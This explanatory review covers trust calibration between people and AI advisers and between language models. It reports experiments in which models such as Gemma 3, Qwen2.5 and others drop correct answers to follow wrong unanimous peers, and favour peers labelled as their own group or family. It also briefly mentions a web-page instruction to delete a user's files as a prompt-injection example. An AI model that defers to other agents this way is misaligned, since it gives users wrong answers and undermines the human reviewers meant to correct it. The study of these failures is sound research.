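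Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unsure predictions or both. The fifth showed both and included a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the AI's performance on the photos that participant saw, and they calculated performance in six ways. They compared people who had read about the limitation with people who had seen no examples. After adjusting for differences between participants, they found that the two groups' calibration differed significantly on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no such difference.

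Reading about the limitation may not have caused this, because the people who read about it had also seen examples, while the comparison group had seen none. In a fairer comparison, with a group that saw the same examples but did not read about the limitation, Ventura and colleagues report no significant difference.

They also found that the set of photos each participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust ratings were from the AI's performance, while the introduction added only about 3%. They take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were.

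But the distance would vary between sets even if people had noticed nothing. Someone who always rates her trust at 70 is exactly right when the AI is 70% accurate on a set, and 20 points too high when it is 50% accurate. The questionnaire results suggest that this happened, because the set of photos explained only 0.2% of the variation in people's scores but 12% of the variation in the distance between those scores and the AI's performance. For the ratings of individual predictions, the figures are 6% and 31%, so people may have noticed a little.

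Calibration did not improve over the 15 photos, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience doesn't always help. But their participants never learned which lesions were cancerous, so they could judge the AI only by its scores, its maps and a short lesson on the signs of melanoma. The finding may not apply to doctors who later see the biopsy results.

Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants seem to have treated the three as nearly the same thing, although researchers distinguish them carefully.

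### When people trust too much and when too little

In these experiments, people clearly got better at telling good advice from bad only when they had access to the AI's own confidence, either as a figure or in words that matched it. The accuracy of that confidence limited the improvement, and Li and colleagues showed how badly people do when it is wrong. Interventions that merely made people more cautious tended to change how much they relied on the AI but barely improved their choice of when to rely on it. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Bansal's experiment.

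Whether overtrust or undertrust does more damage depends largely on how good the AI is. Suppose people disagree with an AI 100 times and follow 66% of its right advice and 56% of its wrong advice, the rates for the group given plain advice in Bo and colleagues' logic task.

| AI right in | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 disagreements | 17 | 28 |
| 90 of 100 disagreements | 31 | 6 |

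Most of people's mistakes come from relying too much on the AI when it is weaker and too little when it is stronger, even though they respond to right and wrong advice exactly the same way in both cases. In reality, people would probably follow the stronger AI more often once they noticed it was better, but they would have to follow it much more often before overreliance became the main problem again.

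Researchers often choose questions that make the AI look worse than it usually is. Bo and colleagues made half the advice on the logic questions wrong to see how people respond to both correct and incorrect advice. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so their sets probably included more hard questions than a random sample would. A participant who expected the AI to be as accurate as it had been in her own use would overtrust it in either experiment, but this would not show that she overtrusts it in everyday use.

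The reverse happened in the ChatBench data that Kong and colleagues analysed, where the AI was much better than the people it advised and they seemed to give its evidence too little weight. The language models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier. As models improve, their users' situation becomes more like the second row of the table, where undertrust causes more wrong answers than overtrust. Overtrust may still do more harm if the few remaining errors are serious, such as a missed tumour.

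People also overtrust AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, they thought answers were more likely to be correct when the explanations were longer. In experiments by Li and colleagues, people followed an AI more often when it was overconfident, but undertrusted the same AI once they learned about its overconfidence.

### From short tasks to ordinary use

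Some features of these experiments probably make people look worse at judging AI than they are. Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the trivia experiments not to look anything up, and participants in the study by Bo and colleagues couldn't ask GPT-4o follow-up questions. In everyday use, someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can look it up, which for many factual questions is the easiest way to check it.

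How often people check AI advice may depend on how the interface displays the model's uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that how finely an interface breaks down this uncertainty affects how people verify the model's output. They also report that people shifted toward relying on the model and its uncertainty cues. A cue meant to prompt people to check the output could therefore become a substitute for checking.

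Other features of these studies probably make people look better at telling good advice from bad than they are in ordinary use. Zhang et al., Bo et al. and Li et al. all had participants answer before seeing any advice, which makes people think about the question and gives them an answer to compare with the AI's. Many ordinary users ask the AI first. Bo et al. acknowledge that their design may have encouraged caution, both because participants answered first and because they could guess that the study was about reliance.

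The participants were mostly members of the public working on subjects they didn't know well. Experts may have more to add when an AI is unsure, a condition Zhang and colleagues think their experiment lacked. The endoscopists in the colonoscopy data were experts but still did slightly worse than the AI alone, though those data cover only one task.

These tasks were also short. Each participant in the disclaimer group saw the warning four times, while someone who uses a chatbot every day would see it thousands of times and might stop reading it. But a daily user who finds out when the AI was wrong has far more chance to learn its weaknesses than someone who sees 15 photos and isn't told the correct diagnoses.

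All the experiments used questions with known answers. Bo and colleagues chose questions that an ordinary person could reason about, and left out factual ones where people either know the answer or don't. They expect people to be more cautious with similar interventions in other kinds of task, but say that open-ended tasks would need more careful definitions of agreement and correctness.

Researchers have begun to look beyond such tasks. Benk and Sokol cite work by Möhle and colleagues (2026) on how support from AI agents affects trust calibration, and by Ojewale and colleagues (2026) on visual uncertainty cues in personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions.

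## AI systems that must judge the opinions of others

In all of these experiments, a person judged an AI's opinions. Henrique and Santos define trust calibration for agents of any kind, so the trustor can also be an AI. Suppose a user asks a language model when a bridge opened, and the model is 80% confident that the answer is 1932. The user remembers 1934, a web page gives 1931, and a second model answers 1934. The first model has to decide how much weight to give each of these opinions. It overtrusts a weak source if it drops a well-founded answer because that source disagrees, and it undertrusts a better source if it ignores that source's correction.

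### Machines that estimate people

Researchers studying human-machine teams considered this reversal before language models became common advisers. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (2023), de Visser, Momen and colleagues propose that the person and the machine continuously adjust their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour to each other. They define trust as a process of "setting and updating a discrete interaction policy towards another agent" in risky situations. A machine can have trust in this sense without having feelings. For example, an AI that reads medical scans might have a policy of showing its diagnosis only after the doctor has entered her own.

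Each partner can calibrate passively, by learning from its prediction errors as in de Visser's 2019 model. A partner aware of this process can also calibrate actively, by trying to help or hamper it. Software that detected a doctor accepting every diagnosis late in her shift might start requesting her reading before showing its own. She would probably become more careful, which would make her earlier record a poor guide to her current ability.

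The experiments that de Visser and colleagues describe measured only people's trust in machines. In one, participants supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. Participants who knew that one drone was right only 70% of the time double-checked even the three perfect drones more than participants whose drones were all perfect. It would be useful to know whether machines make the same mistake about people, trusting reliable people less because someone else in the group is unreliable.

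Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, divide a machine's trust in a person, which they call *artificial trust*, into beliefs about whether she can do a task (competence) and whether she will (willingness). The machine can observe neither directly, so it relies on cues. A person's scores and times suggest her ability. Helping one teammate more than others suggests benevolence towards that teammate, while abandoning tasks, or saying one thing and doing another, suggests a lack of integrity. She may skip a task because the reward isn't worth the effort, so a machine that counted only completed tasks could mistake unwillingness for incompetence.

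A machine could use these estimates to divide up work, taking on the tasks its partner can't or would rather not do. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) propose testing this in a simulated rescue mission in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*. One version of the machine would ignore the person's preferences, another would use them to allocate tasks, and a third would also show the person the allocation before the first mission. They say there is no ground truth for checking whether the machine's trust in a person matches that person's trustworthiness, so they would judge it by team performance and by the person's satisfaction and trust.

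That is an indirect test of calibration, because a capable robot that badly underrated its partner might do most of the work itself, and the team could still succeed. The robot would also see little of what its partner can do, just as an operator who switches off a distrusted machine learns little about it.

### Advice of stated accuracy

Questions with known answers allow a more exact test. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one, or they left the other model's answer blank. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could vary its accuracy and answer. They calculated Gemma's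 confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled to match its actual accuracy.

If Gemma has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy q gives the opposite answer, an ideal reasoner would revise to

new confidence = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser that is 70% accurate disagrees, Gemma's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, Gemma's confidence should rise to 90%. In general, Gemma should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than Gemma's initial confidence.

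Gemma switched far more readily than that when it couldn't see its first answer. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the cut-offs were 92% and 96%. On average, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement raised it by about 1.1 times as much.

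Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on Gemma, which switched in 39% of cases after opposing advice, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Even when the advice was blank, Gemma's confidence was 21 points too high with its answer visible, although seeing the answer added no new information. The tendency to stick with the visible answer disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

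The two errors partly cancel. When Gemma could see its first answer and received opposing advice, its confidence was only about 9 points above the ideal on average. A test of that condition alone would have suggested that Gemma weighed advice fairly well.

GPT-4o made both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but Kumaran and colleagues had no access to its probabilities, so they couldn't compare its confidence with the ideal. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice at all.

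The formula used in this comparison assumes that the two models' errors are independent, but the prompt said that the adviser had trained on exactly the same dataset. If the models learned the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, so Gemma's response to agreement, which was nearly ideal under the formula, may have been too strong.

### When several models agree

A model in a larger system may see several opinions at once. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after seeing four other "assistants" agree on a different answer. The assistants' answer was correct whenever the model's first answer was wrong, and wrong otherwise.

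The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). As with Schemmer's two ratios for people, a sum of about 100% means a model can't tell right advice from wrong.

| Questions | Instruction | Kept right answer | Adopted right advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 134.5% |
| MMLU | Reconsider the question | 82.8% | 44.3% | 127.1% |
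| GPQA | None | 41.1% | 70.0% | 111.1% |
| SimpleQA | None | 17.8% | 94.3% | 112.1% |
| MMLU, answers a model can work out | None | 70.7% | 62.9% | 133.6% |
| MMLU, answers a model can work out | Reason step by step first | 77.9% | 72.5% | 150.4% |

Asking a model to reconsider the question made it reject more wrong advice, but it rejected even more right advice. Four other instructions that asked for an immediate answer produced much the same trade-off. Reasoning step by step led models to reject more wrong advice and less right advice, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often work out the answer themselves.

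The low figure for SimpleQA doesn't prove that the models overtrusted the assistants. The models got only about 9% of these questions right on their own, so following four sources that agree could be sensible. Following them would be a mistake where a model had good reason to be sure of its own answer, but Hussain and Nielbo didn't keep the probabilities that might have shown where this happened.

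Models also differed in how often they switched to the assistants' wrong answer. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat did so in 1.8% of cases and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat in 83.7%. More accurate models tended to switch less often, but model size made no clear difference. Wrong assistants who claimed to be "absolutely certain" were less persuasive than those who only stated an answer. Giving a reason made wrong assistants slightly more persuasive on average, even though the reason was only that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation".

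Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that wrong majorities do more harm than right ones do good. They showed four small models the answers of six peers. When all six were wrong, the models abandoned 63% of their right answers, and when all six were right, the models corrected 52% of their wrong ones.

Qu and colleagues report a larger asymmetry when they use a mixed group of peers as the baseline. Compared with that group, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful ones by only 19. But in the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already had the most support, so making that support unanimous had less effect.

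The average also hides two different failures. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96% of its right answers when its peers were wrong and corrected 98% of its wrong answers, so it followed almost any unanimous group. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18% of its right answers and corrected only 5% of its wrong ones, so it mostly ignored its peers, even when its own answer was wrong.

### Who the advice comes from

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, kept the advice the same and changed only who had supposedly given it. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on questions that each model had answered correctly alone. Seven peers then all gave the same wrong answer. Without source labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

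| Labels | Peers in the model's own group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The colours carry no information about accuracy, so the difference between 16.4% and 4.2% shows trust that is unwarranted in Jacovi's sense. Models also followed a wrong majority significantly more often when it was labelled as AIs than when it was unlabelled. Labelling the majority as human or as the model's own family made no significant difference.

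Adding a peer who gave the right answer didn't always help. When the majority came from the model's own group and the lone dissenter from the other group, models followed the wrong majority 21.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. This effect was smallest when the dissenter was human, but it is still worrying for anyone who relies on one human reviewer to correct several AI agents.

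Describing the peers as "safety-aligned" raised the rate to 19.6%, and describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. Neither label is much evidence of whether a peer can answer a multiple-choice question, and the models could not check whether the label was true.

When models reasoned before answering, the rate without labels fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. Systems that reason by default may therefore be less vulnerable, though Soffer and colleagues point out that operators often limit reasoning to save money. The majority was wrong in every trial, so the experiment can't show whether models that resisted it had become better at judging advice or just less influenced by any advice, good or bad.

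### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* and OpenAI's *Model Spec* describe how each company wants its models to behave. According to Soffer and colleagues, who read the constitution and the December 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, the documents' guidance on other agents is mainly about authority. They specify whose instructions a model should follow and that it should treat the outputs of tools and subagents as information. Anthropic names three "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic itself, operators who build on its models, and users.

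These rules help when a web page contains an instruction such as "delete the user's files", because instructions on a web page have no authority. They don't settle whether the model should believe a factual claim on the page, such as that a bridge opened in 1931. Soffer and colleagues conclude that neither document specifies how much weight the model should give another agent's answer when it contradicts the model's own.

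The documents also describe aims, which training may not achieve. Anthropic itself warns that "Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

### How the three ideals apply to a model

Matching trust to capability is easier to test in a model than in a person, because researchers can read a probability for each answer and work out how much an opinion changed it, without a questionnaire. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma gave an opposing adviser with 60% accuracy roughly the weight an ideal reasoner would give one with 92% accuracy. But when advisers agreed with it, Gemma gave their opinions close to the right weight. No single level of trust describes Gemma, because its trust in an adviser depended on whether the adviser agreed with it.

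Models face the same problem as people in judging whether a particular opinion is right. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, reasoning helped models accept right advice and reject wrong advice only on questions where they could often work out the answer themselves, which are the questions where they least need advice. Hussain and Nielbo expect searching for information or running a tool to help with other questions, but they haven't tested this.

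Researchers can calculate exactly how a model should best use the available information, provided they tell it how accurate its advisers are. Kumaran and colleagues gave models this information, but the studies of majorities didn't. Even with those figures, a model would need to know how often its advisers make the same errors. Suppose it is 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and four advisers, each right 70% of the time, all disagree. If everyone's errors are independent, its confidence should fall to 23%. If the four advisers are copies of one model that always answer alike, they count as a single opinion, and its confidence should fall only to 79%.

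Models of the same family probably share more errors than models of different families, so agreement within a family should usually count for less. But the models in Soffer's experiment tended to follow a wrong majority from their own family more often than one labelled GPT. Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees any others, because an agent that copies the majority adds a vote but no evidence. Answering first prevents copying, but models that learned the same mistake in training will still agree on it.
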